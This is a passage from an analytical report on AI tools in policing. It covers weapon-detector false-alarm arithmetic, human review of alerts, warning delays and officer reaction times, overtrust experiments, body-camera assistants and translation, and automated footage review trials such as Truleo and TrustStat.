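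Weapon detectors could have a similar gap if they do worse with dark-skinned hands in poor light, and an average error rate could hide it. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% for one group and 3% for another, and police meet both equally often. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% rate, even though people in the second group would be three times as likely to set off a false "gun" alert.

Equal error rates wouldn't make the burden of false alarms equal either. If police stop one group twice as often per head, its members will face twice as many false alarms per head.

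### How many alerts would be correct

Suppose a vendor offers a gun detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of guns, and 98% specificity, meaning it raises no alert in 98% of encounters without a gun. A department runs it on 100,000 encounters, and someone is holding a gun in one of every 200.

That makes 500 encounters with a gun. The detector catches 450 and misses 50. In the other 99,500 it raises a false alarm 2% of the time, which is 1,990 false alarms. Of its 2,440 alerts, 450 are correct, so its precision is 18%. In general:

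precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same detector would perform very differently in other settings. The rates in this table are invented. The last row represents a department that uses the detector only when a caller has reported a gun.

| Encounters with a gun in hand | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed guns | Precision |
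|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 45 | 1,999 | 5 | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 450 | 1,990 | 50 | 18% |
| 1 in 5 | 18,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 92% |

The detector's precision is excellent on the last kind of call, but using it only there would have drawbacks. Officers on these calls already expect a gun, so a correct alert adds less to what they know. A false alert reinforces their fear, and in Taylor's simulator officers who expected a gun were already much too likely to shoot a man holding a phone. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring on these calls, since about one in forty encounters without one would still involve a gun.

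For half of the alerts to be correct at a base rate of one in 200, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about 0.45% of encounters without a gun. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit would be about 0.05%, or one encounter in 2,000. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of ordinary encounters. The British pilot had only 27 recordings, most of them dramatic, so it can't measure such a rate.

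These figures are based on one test per encounter, but live software repeats the test every few seconds. If it wrongly reports a gun in only 0.1% of ten-second windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in a five-minute encounter (30 windows) is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. A detector advertised with 99.9% specificity per window could therefore produce more false alarms than the detector above, which has 98% specificity per encounter.

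The chance of a false alarm rises to about 16% in an encounter lasting half an hour. Trainers want officers to take their time when it is safe, so the encounters officers handle most patiently would produce the most false alarms.

This calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which they aren't. A phone that looks like a gun in one window will probably look like one in the next, so false alarms would cluster in fewer encounters than the formula suggests. Waiting until the system detects a gun in two windows in a row would remove brief glitches, but it would do little about the phone, because its errors persist across windows, and it would delay every correct alert.

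### Checking alerts from a control room

Several companies deal with false alarms by having a person check the alerts. Axon Vision runs inside Fusus, Axon's software for real-time crime centres, and analyses live feeds from cameras that the agency selects. Axon's *See what matters sooner* lists fights, unresponsive people, fires, unauthorised entry and vehicle collisions among the events Vision can flag, but not weapons. Vision doesn't identify faces or score how dangerous someone is.

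An alert appears next to the live video and a location. According to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026), control-room staff can then look at nearby cameras before deciding what to do. When the software is less certain, Axon has trained reviewers check first. That helps with borderline cases, but a mistake made with high confidence, like the one alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit, would go straight to the control room.

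Axon's *Rethinking vision* (2026) set out a plan to start in lower-risk settings and release the product early in the fourth quarter of 2026. In April the company was still developing performance benchmarks (Axon, 2026). Starting where mistakes do less harm is sensible, but good results in a shop with fixed cameras and steady lighting won't show how the software performs on video from a camera worn on an officer's chest.

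Axon's newer product, Guardian, does use body-worn cameras. Axon (2026) says its Escalation Detection feature scans live video for "potential conflicts" and alerts the control room, where a person watches the stream and decides whether the officer needs help. Axon announced it in October 2026 without giving a release date or error rates.

Gun alerts from other companies can reach the same screens. ZeroEyes' *Technology Partner Integration* describes how a trained analyst at ZeroEyes confirms that a gun is visible before the company sends the alert to Fusus. A good reviewer could remove most of the false alarms in the 18% example. If she rejected 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly rejected 5% of the real guns, about 428 correct alerts and 199 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 68%, but 22 more guns would be missed.

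This calculation assumes that an image that fools the software won't also fool the reviewer. In December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student with a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The boy was in camouflage and holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). Police recognised the clarinet when they reviewed the school's cameras.

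A reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacked, such as a second camera, the previous minute of video, or the knowledge that the school band is practising. In the garden, she might have only the officer's camera, with the same 12 pixels the software analysed. She would also know the software had flagged a weapon, which could make her more likely to see one. After rejecting hundreds of false alarms, she might instead dismiss the real ones.

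The check also takes time, about two minutes at Kenwood. Nobody seems to have published timings for a check during a live police encounter, so this is a rough estimate. The systems in the British pilot took between 24 and 39 seconds to process each minute of video. At about that speed, a ten-second window would take roughly six seconds to process once recorded. If the reviewer then needs ten seconds to open the stream and look, and five to radio the officer, the warning would arrive about half a minute after the man picks up the object.

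An alert that takes half a minute arrives in time if the officers are still talking to him from behind the car, but far too late if he is running. Faster software could save perhaps ten of those seconds, but a person would still need time to look and speak. Sending alerts directly to officers would save that time, but nobody would filter out the false ones, which are more than four in five in the 18% example.

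### Seeing an object and inferring intent

Even if software identifies the knife correctly, the officer may still know little about whether the man will attack. California's rule defines an imminent threat by ability, opportunity and intent. Video can help establish ability by showing what the man is holding, and opportunity by showing how far away he is. Intent is much harder to judge, because a man with a knife by his thigh may be about to attack or may have forgotten he is holding it.

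One of the British pilot's 16 event types, for example, is "victim mistaken for a suspect", in which officers looking at the same scene as the camera restrain someone who turns out to be the victim. The restraint is visible on video, but the mistake becomes clear only when someone learns who did what.

Axon's standard for Vision is that "if a signal cannot be clearly defined and validated, it does not ship." Guardian's other announced feature, Approach Alert, warns an officer when the door of a stopped vehicle opens. It would meet that standard easily, because a door is either open or closed. "Escalation" is much harder to define. If the software relied on raised voices, the officer's own shouting could set it off, as could a man shouting at someone who isn't there.

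People don't agree on such judgments either. Of the same 500 windows, one of the two Rochester annotators thought 278 were worth reviewing and the other thought 59 were. They disagreed most about interactions between officers and members of the public. Neither set of labels could be called wrong, but software trained on the first annotator's would raise almost five times as many alerts as software trained on the second's.

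There is still a reasonable case for Escalation Detection. An officer who is losing a fight may be unable to reach her radio, and control room staff who notice could send help. If the alert is false, they lose a few seconds checking the video. The risk grows if staff pass the software's label to other officers, who may then drive to a loud conversation expecting "an escalating conflict".

The software should therefore follow Sit-D's camera-view exercise and give messages such as "object in right hand, too dark to identify". The clinician behind the second car would find "both hands empty" more useful, but that is also the most dangerous message to get wrong. The clinician, who is unarmed, would come out from behind the car, and the officers might be slower to react if the man did have the knife. Until someone has measured how often the software misses a knife at that distance and in that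 light, the officers should check the man's hands themselves.

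## Giving advice to an officer on the scene

A body-worn camera could give an officer spoken warnings while she watches a man's hands. Some cameras already translate for officers and answer questions about department policy, and adding warnings would be a small technical step. But a warning would have to reach her in time, and she would have to understand it while frightened and decide whether to believe it.

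### How long a warning takes

Suppose the man picks up a knife and the software detects it. The table follows the warning from the camera to the officer's reaction. Its figures come from separate studies and estimates, so the total is only a rough guide.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | up to 10 seconds | length of one video window |
| Model | about 6 seconds | speed of the systems in the British pilot |
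| Delivery and hearing | about 1 second | saying "possible knife" aloud |
| Understanding | about 0.5 seconds | officers responding to a pattern of lights |
| Acting | 0.1 seconds to pull a trigger, 1.5 seconds to draw and fire | reaction tests and a police training drill |

Mustafa and Husain ran the British pilot on systems for reviewing recordings, so software designed for live use could be quicker. *A scientific examination of the 21-foot rule* (Sandel, Martaindale and Blair, 2020) summarises the research behind the last two rows. Officers who had to pull a trigger when a light came on took 0.31 seconds, including 0.08 seconds to move the finger. When they first had to interpret several rows of lights, they took 0.56 seconds. Understanding a spoken phrase probably takes longer.

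The stages take about 18 seconds in total if the officer already has her gun out, and 19 if she has to draw it. These totals don't include any check by a control room.

Attacks are much faster. Sandel and colleagues asked 76 students to run 21 feet (6.4 metres) as if charging at an officer, and timed them with lasers. The average run took 1.5 seconds and the slowest took 1.83.

Officers have even less time when the suspect has a gun. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) studied officers who already had a gun aimed at a suspect whose own gun was not pointed at them. The researchers told some suspects to surrender and the rest to try to shoot the officer. According to Police1, they reviewed video of 159 exchanges of fire frame by frame. Suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after they began to move, and officers fired after 0.39 seconds.

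Faster computers would shorten only the first two stages. Even if the software took no time, the officer would need about 1.6 seconds to hear two words, understand them and pull the trigger. The officers in the experiment needed about a quarter of that because they reacted to what they saw. A spoken warning about an attack the officer can already see will therefore nearly always come too late.

Blair and colleagues argue from their timings that it is unreasonable to expect an officer to wait until an armed suspect makes a move. The timings are more convincing than the argument, because the experiment can't show how often someone who ignores an order to drop a gun goes on to shoot, and an officer behind solid cover is in less danger if the suspect fires first. Another Police1 article draws a more useful lesson from such studies, that officers should use time and distance early, as ICAT teaches.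 A message that takes 20 seconds can still help an officer do that.

### What fear does to hearing and sight

An officer in danger may not hear the message at all. Blair and colleagues describe interviews by Klinger and Brunson with 80 officers about 113 incidents in which they had shot someone. Officers reported muffled sounds in 82% of the cases and tunnel vision in 51%. Most of those who had such distortions noticed them both before they fired and during the shooting. The officers were recalling terrifying events, and the researchers found some of them through other participants, so the percentages may not hold for police in general. But Blair and colleagues point out that an officer in this state may not hear someone shouting that the suspect is harmless. She may also miss a message from a small speaker on her chest.

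Sandel and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which people under stress made decisions before considering all the available facts. Another fact may not help a stressed officer who has already stopped weighing them.

Officers can miss a gun in plain view even when nobody is in a fight. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, had 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers approach a parked car whose driver had run a stop sign. A handgun lay in full view on the passenger side of the dashboard, but 58% of the trainees and 33% of the experienced officers did not notice it. It made little difference whether the driver was polite or furious.

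This finding suggests that an officer who is listening to a machine may miss something in front of her. It is also the best argument for live weapon alerts, because these officers had time to act on one. While a driver searches for his licence, software has many seconds to spot a gun the officer has overlooked. However, the chest camera would need a view of the dashboard, and the department would have to tolerate the false alarms.

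### Following bad advice

Some people follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which researchers call overtrust. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence.

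A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that it would disagree with them at random half the time, whether they were right or wrong. They could change their answers before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation a drone strike causes.

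In the first experiment, 135 people, mostly students, worked with a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Accuracy was 72.1% for first answers and fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The fall makes sense because people who are right 72% of the time will be right in most of their disagreements with a random adviser.

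In the second experiment, 423 American adults recruited online reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Some participants got the advice from a plain machine that displayed it in a text box, and they still changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. Designers should therefore not expect a flatter voice, or no voice, to prevent overtrust.

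Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no new information. In both experiments, participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. If police officers react the same way, a false "no weapon" might sway them more than a false "weapon", which would endanger the officer rather than the man.

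In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university news article, Holbrook suggests that the findings could apply when AI influences police to use lethal force. That is plausible, but the experiments differ greatly from police work. No one took part as a police officer, there was no time limit, and the researchers call the task not particularly stressful. The most important difference is that participants could not look again at the symbol after it vanished, whereas an officer can look at the man's hands, move to see them better, or ask him a question.

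Experiments with random advice also can't show what good advice would do. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, and its mistakes had been independent of the participants' mistakes, it would have been right in about 78% of disagreements. If participants had then switched as often as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 83%. Weapon alerts are a harder case because so many of them would be false.

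### Ignoring advice

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, and then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

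The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The gap in overtrust remained when the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. This information made no such difference among the public. Telling trained people honestly how well a system has done in tests might therefore help them trust it the right amount.

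Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems to include people who were already right and received advice that matched their answer. The number of trials analysed equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested a task closer to a shooting decision. In 2024, 81 Australian officer cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of an AI object detector. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, cadets made more mistakes when the person held a camera rather than a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably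 reduce those mistakes. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

*New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers' judgment* (2023), from the Dutch police-algorithm research project ALGOPOL, describes an experiment in which police officers trusted a predictive system only when it confirmed what they already thought. Adding an explanation to the recommendation did not change this. The experiment did not involve the use of force.

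One explanation for most of these results is that people defer to a machine when they can't check its advice and ignore it when they believe their own eyes. If so, an officer is most likely to follow an alert when the light is bad and the object is small, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong. Taylor's dispatch priming experiment is consistent with this, because his officers heard the update before they could see the man. But nobody appears to have published an experiment in which police officers received live AI advice during a simulated use-of-force encounter.

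### What officers can use now

The products now on sale mostly answer questions. Axon launched Axon Assistant in April 2025 on its Body 4 camera. The officer presses a button and speaks, and the camera answers aloud. The assistant began with translation. *Axon Assistant* (2025), a product description, lists support for more than 50 languages and for general questions, which the assistant answers from the web.

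By early 2026 officers could also ask about their own agency's information. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives examples such as looking up a licence plate, asking for the suspect's description on the current call, and asking whether policy allows an officer to demand ID from someone filming her. Motorola Solutions sells a rival called Assist Chat, and its *What’s new with Assist Chat* (2026) announced policy checks on the SVX, a combined body camera and radio microphone.

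The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says Axon's policy tool, Policy Chat, uses retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical system of this kind, the department uploads its manual, and software cuts it into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It gives these passages and the question to a language model, which writes the answer.

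This is safer than letting a language model answer from memory, because the officer can compare the answer with the source, but it can still go wrong. Suppose the officer in the garden asks, "Can I use a Taser on a man with a knife?" The force chapter of her manual might allow it against an armed person who threatens someone, while the mental health chapter requires her to wait for a supervisor unless there is immediate danger. If the software retrieves only the force chapter, its advice will be wrong even though every sentence is accurate. The model could also change "must" to "should", or the department could forget to remove last year's version of the manual.

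A department's manual is sometimes wrong. In the 1980s John Tueller, a police lieutenant in Salt Lake City, found that a person could run 21 feet in about the time an officer took to draw and fire. He treated anything closer as a danger zone. Some agencies turned this into a rule that 21 feet is a safe distance, but Sandel and colleagues concluded from their own tests that it is not enough. If a manual still contains that rule, a policy assistant will repeat it and cite the manual.

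### The case for and against policy answers

Axon argues that officers already look things up, and that a voice assistant lets them do so without looking down. Axon (2025) lists fewer visual distractions among the product's benefits. Otherwise, officers often use a phone, or a manual that can run to hundreds of pages. Jeff Kunins, Axon's technology chief, previously worked on voice assistants at Amazon. According to *More Than Just a Body Camera* (Peluso, 2025), he resisted putting one on body cameras until he thought the technology was reliable enough.

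Axon also cites an independent study, which it does not name, in which Policy Chat returned answers 44% faster than traditional policy services. That figure doesn't show how often the answers are right, which an officer also needs to know. In its *AI Era Plan Q2 2025 Update* (2025), Axon promises that Policy Chat always links to the source document. An officer at a desk can use the link to check the answer, but an officer listening to her camera can't read it.

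The ACLU's objections come partly from a former police commander. He feared that officers would skip their training because they could "just ask the AI in the field", and that they would half-listen to the answer while talking to a victim. Patrol officers in his department needed only about 35 policies, and he thought they should know them thoroughly. The ACLU also objects that Axon advertises instant answers and confident decisions while warning officers to check the official policy, which leaves the officer responsible if she trusts a wrong answer.

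The distraction objection is persuasive for a dangerous call, where an officer who has to ask whether she may use force is already in trouble. It is weaker for the question about filming, which she can ask from her car. There seem to be no published data on whether officers with policy assistants learn less, but a department could find out by testing them on those 35 policies without the assistant. The ACLU itself considers Policy Chat less worrying than AI-written police reports.

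### Live translation

Translation has a clearer link to force, because someone who doesn't understand "show me your hands" can look just like someone who refuses. According to Axon's update, Tampa's police used to face language delays of more than 20 minutes. An officer may not be able to wait that long for an interpreter, and a frightened officer may shout the same English words louder.

The software has to recognise the officer's speech, translate it and speak the result, then do the same for the reply. Axon says the translation arrives "in seconds". That is fast enough for "Are you hurt?" or "An ambulance is coming", but not for a command to a man who is already running.

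Translation errors matter most in short commands. "Drop it" can mean "let go of the knife" or "stop talking about this", and the software has to choose one meaning. Shouting and background noise make mistakes more likely. An officer can reduce the risk by using plain sentences and asking for an action she can see. "Please hold up both hands" is better than "Do you understand?", because a frightened person may answer yes to anything.

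Axon acknowledges that existing methods such as human interpreters will remain critical. Its examples of successful translation come from customers and don't include error rates for distressed speakers. Nobody seems to have measured whether live translation reduces the use of force. But a trial would be fairly easy to justify, because the likely benefit is large and officers can request a human interpreter at the same time.

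### Sound, screen, vibration or another person

Spoken advice can reach an officer without making her look away from the scene, but it competes with the conversation she is having. If it comes from her body camera's speaker, the man she is talking to hears it too. "Possible knife" could make him think she is about to shoot, and someone who is already hearing voices may be frightened by a voice from the camera. An earpiece keeps the message private but makes it harder for her to hear him.

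A screen lets an officer check an address, a photograph or the words of a policy when she chooses, but she has to look away from the person in front of her. Smart glasses would put the text in her line of sight, but she might still miss what is beyond it. Simons and Schlosser describe an early flight-simulator study in which four airline pilots landed using instruments projected into their forward view. Two never saw another jet sitting on the runway, and the other two reacted too late. The study had only four pilots and no comparison group, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often or whether the display caused it.

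Vibration alerts are private and leave an officer's eyes and ears free. However, they can convey only a few messages, such as "check your radio" or "backup has arrived", which officers must learn in advance. An officer may not feel the vibration during a struggle, and in a crisis she could forget what a particular pattern means.

The message could also go to a supervisor further back. Police often split the work at a scene so that one officer talks while another watches for danger, and the supervisor has more attention to spare than either of them. The supervisor can ignore a bad alert or wait for a pause before passing on a useful one. This adds delay and another point at which the message can change, as happened at Kenwood High School. The supervisor can also overtrust the software. Still, if the officers have cover and time, the supervisor seems the best recipient for anything longer than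 a couple of words.

### Advice on request or unasked

Axon chose a push-to-talk button partly so that officers would feel in control. An officer who asks for advice is also ready to listen when it arrives. Holbrook and colleagues suggest, based on an experiment about planning healthy meals, that giving AI advice only on request, or making people deliberate first, might reduce overtrust. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because every participant had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

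The bigger weakness of giving advice only on request is that an officer can't ask about something she hasn't noticed. None of the officers who missed the gun on the dashboard would have pressed a button to ask about it. An officer also can't know that the sister has just found the missing knife in the sink. News like that justifies an interruption, because someone has checked it and it corrects a belief that could get the man shot.

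Officers would soon stop listening to a system that sent them everything unasked. Motorola's Jeremiah Nelson, who sells these tools, told Peluso that AI "can become a distraction" if it bombards officers with options. A sensible default is for the system to wait for a question and interrupt only with a few kinds of message, which the department should list in a written intervention rule.

### Barricades and long stand-offs

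Suppose the man goes indoors, locks the door and refuses to come out. If nobody inside is in immediate danger, the police now have hours. A supervisor takes charge, and a trained negotiator starts talking to the man through the door or by phone. Negotiators commonly work with a second person who listens and passes them notes, so someone already has the job of receiving advice and deciding whether to pass it on.

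Software could keep a running record of what the man has said and what the police have promised him. It could remind the team that he became calmer when his sister mentioned his dog, or brief a new negotiator when the first one is exhausted. It could also search earlier calls to the address for anything that helped. A half-minute delay would hardly matter for these tasks.

The record would contain mistakes, especially about who said what, so each entry should link to the recording. The note-taker should replay the recording before anyone acts on a threat. Suggestions about what to say need more caution than the record, since better communication did not lead to less force in the Virginia Beach trial. No published trial seems to have tested AI support in a police stand-off. A department could begin with training exercises, in which negotiators use the record and researchers count how often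 it misleads them.

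## Using AI after the encounter: footage review, officer risk scores and reports

Once the man in the garden is in an ambulance, a half-minute delay no longer matters. Software can process the officer's recording overnight, and a person can check the results before anyone acts on them. The officer may meet someone else in crisis next week, and what she learns from this call could affect how she responds. At present she will probably learn nothing from the recording, because nobody will watch it. Michael White, a criminologist and former deputy sheriff, estimates in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, prosecutors and communities often review less than 5% of footage.

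### From recording to supervisor

The best-studied review software, made by the American company Truleo, analyses only the audio. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024), such programs use speech recognition to produce a rough transcript, which language software corrects. They then search the transcript for keywords and patterns, and label passages as, for example, an explanation, an insult or an arrest. Truleo rates officers' professionalism from what they say. Supervisors choose which events should trigger an email, and watch the clip when one arrives.

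In Richland County, South Carolina, the software analyses a recording about 10 to 15 minutes after upload, according to the National Policing Institute's *April* (2025). White describes automatic emails to officers that praise them for a highly professional encounter, or for staying patient with someone who is angry.

The ratings depend on simple rules. According to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), officers earn credit towards "professionalism" when they use more than 25 words to explain something. The officer in the garden would earn credit for saying, "Your sister rang us because you haven't slept for three days and she's worried about you, so we've asked an ambulance to come and check you're all right," which is 28 words. A man in his state might follow "You're not in trouble" more easily, but that is too short to earn her credit.

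Software that analyses only sound can also miss force. If two officers take hold of the man's arms without speaking, the transcript may contain nothing to label. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* describes products that also analyse the video, including facial expressions and body movements.

Supervisors can use software to decide which footage to watch first, but they should still check a random sample of the rest. Keita and colleagues sorted 500 short windows of video by how unusual the Rochester footage-review software rated them. The stricter of two human reviewers considered 60% of the top 25 high priority, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Yet she would have missed 42 of her 90 high-priority windows if she had skipped everything the software classed as "boring".

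### Trials of automated review

Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, told MIT Technology Review that uses of force fell 36% at one customer, the police department in Alameda, California. That figure comes from the company's own study. Outside researchers have since run randomised trials, with less impressive results.

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led trials in Richland County and in Aurora, Colorado. Aurora's police were under a consent decree, a binding agreement to reform. Undark (2024) reports that city attorneys expected Truleo to help the department comply sooner. Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months, according to a Denver Post report carried in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. In Richland County, highly professional behaviour nearly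 doubled among deputies who could see how the software rated them.

The published study, *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the findings "mixed but positive" because each agency improved on a different measure. It attributes the difference to the agencies' circumstances. This is plausible, since officers under outside supervision have more reason to avoid bad language, but the two agencies differ in too many other ways to be sure. By the time the first results came out, Aurora had let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse.

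These results concern how officers talk, and the ratings appear to come from Truleo. Officers who learn what the software rewards can therefore raise their scores without treating anyone better. Some officers told Adams's team that they were deliberately adapting to the software's scoring rules. Adams wonders whether this matters if they behave as they should. White, who heard much the same from officers in Arizona, thinks explaining more is an important change in itself and may stop encounters from escalating.

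The effect of gaming depends on what the score rewards. Officers who avoid insults only to raise their scores still insult people less, but a score based on word count may only lead them to make longer speeches. Even real improvements in communication may not reduce force, as the Virginia Beach training trial found. A designer could limit gaming by having people who haven't seen the scores judge a sample of the same encounters.

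The Arizona trial by Watts, White and Malm, reported in *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, did measure force. The trial randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande to work with or without Truleo for six months. In both departments, officers with Truleo were more likely to earn "high professionalism" ratings, but the difference could easily have been chance. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes.

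The two departments have just under 100 officers between them. If the half with Truleo used force as often as the comparison group in Chicago's Sit-D trial, they would record only about eleven uses of force in six months. Three or four fewer would look like a large effect but could be due to chance. The trial justifies running a larger one, but not buying the software to reduce force.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported the Arizona research. It discloses that it has also given money to Truleo and to local governments seeking to use Truleo's tools. The researchers reported their weak results anyway, but the next trial would be more persuasive if its funder had not supported Truleo.

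### Finding patterns in what officers say

Researchers can also use footage to find problems across a whole department. In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York's police were stopping people unlawfully and profiling them by race, and it appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. With the court's approval, Voigt, Camp and colleagues tested whether officers' words reveal what kind of encounter took place (*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, 2026).

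New York law divides these encounters into levels. At the lowest level, an officer may only ask for information. At Level 3, the person isn't free to leave, so the officer needs reasonable suspicion and must file a report. If the officer doesn't file one, supervisors may never learn of the stop, and any figure for force per stop will be wrong.

The researchers transcribed the recordings and trained models to recognise Level 3 stops from officers' language. According to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026), the models classified stops with over 80% accuracy and inadequately documented stops with over 70%. Reviewers who watched the 25% of footage that the models ranked as most suspicious could find more than half of the undocumented stops that earlier manual audits had identified. A random quarter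 of the footage would contain about a quarter of them, so using the models would roughly double the number that reviewers find. Reviewers would still miss many undocumented stops in the remaining footage.

The team used cross-validation, which *AI for Research* describes as repeatedly training and testing a model on different parts of the data. This guards against a model that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't show how well the models would work in another city.

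The study also found that officers rarely asked clearly for permission to search. The word "search" appeared in about 46% of consent searches and "consent" in about 13%. Only 3.2% contained both words and a question confirming that the person agreed, as the department's guide recommends. In low-level encounters, officers' language was more like that of a Level 3 stop when they spoke to Black and Hispanic people than when they spoke to white people, partly because they used more commands and profanity. Trainers can use these findings to identify specific phrases to work on, though the study didn't test whether changing them reduces force.

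The opening of an encounter may be especially informative. Rho, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct*, analysed the officer's first 45 words, about 27 seconds, in 577 traffic stops of Black drivers in one American city. They classed the 81 stops that ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest as escalated. Officers opened with an order in 22% of the escalated stops and 8% of the others, and gave no reason for the stop in 38% of the escalated stops and 15% of the others.

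A model given only those 45 words predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, on a test set with equal numbers of escalated and ordinary stops. On the street, about one stop in seven escalated. If the model were equally accurate for both kinds of stop, only about 28% of those it marked as escalated would actually have escalated. That might be good enough for choosing recordings for a trainer to watch, but far too inaccurate for judging an officer.

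The opening order may also be a sign of escalation rather than its cause. An officer who already suspects a driver may be more likely both to give an order and to search the car. Rho and colleagues found that no driver in the escalated stops refused a command or question in those first moments, and the difference in language remained when they controlled for the officer's stated legal reason for the stop. But they accept they can't know everything an officer had in mind. They excluded the only two stops in which police used force, so the study can't show that a better opening prevents force.

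Still, giving the reason for a stop early takes the officer little effort. In a second experiment, 188 Black men listened to recordings of the openings and worried more about force when the stop was one that had escalated. Footage can also show whether training changes how officers talk to drivers. In Oakland, officers who had taken a communication course offered drivers more reassurance and clearer reasons for the stop, according to the University of Michigan's *Body camera footage reveals benefits of police training* (2024).

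### Using AI to score a training trial

People usually do this scoring by watching hundreds of clips, which is slow and expensive. In *Artificial intelligence in police research*, the team behind the Virginia Beach trial tested whether software would have reached the same conclusion. They ran the trial's footage through TrustStat, which analyses speech and video, without data on which officers had taken the course. Polis Solutions makes both TrustStat and the course.

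The human observers had found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. TrustStat did not reproduce either finding, though it did rate trained officers as more respectful, calmer and better in tone. Both methods suggested that the course improved communication, but a trainer who wanted to know which habits had changed would need the human observers.

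The two sets of scores were only loosely related. The strongest correlation was −0.38, between repeating commands and TrustStat's respect rating (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). TrustStat's "clarity" rating rose when officers gave more commands, so a department that rewarded high clarity ratings might encourage a habit the course was trying to reduce. Polis refused to explain how it calculates the scores, citing trade secrets. The researchers recommend such tools only as a first pass.

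A federally funded test had a more favourable result, but the evidence is weak. In *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, Dolly, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had community members, academics and police supervisors rate ten Dallas recordings for procedural justice. The groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.5, with no statistically significant difference. Before the comparison, the researchers had stretched TrustStat's raw scores to fit the range of the human scores, which makes similar medians less surprising. Ten recordings are also too few to rule out a real difference, and several of the report's contributors work for Polis.

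The researchers left out recordings with force, poor light or a lot of noise. Even so, TrustStat differed most from the human raters on two recordings of people in apparent mental distress, who said little or nothing to the officers. It scored one of these encounters 17.2 for "participation", or how far the officer gave the person a say, while each group of human raters averaged about 11.4. The man in the garden doesn't answer either, so software like this might give the officer a high participation score even though they aren't having a conversation.

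### Predicting which officers are at risk

Dolly and colleagues suggest adding footage scores to early-warning systems, which identify officers at high risk of misconduct. Departments have used such systems for decades, usually with fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force in six months. A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but it can flag a careful officer on a busy night shift and miss a reckless one on a quiet shift.

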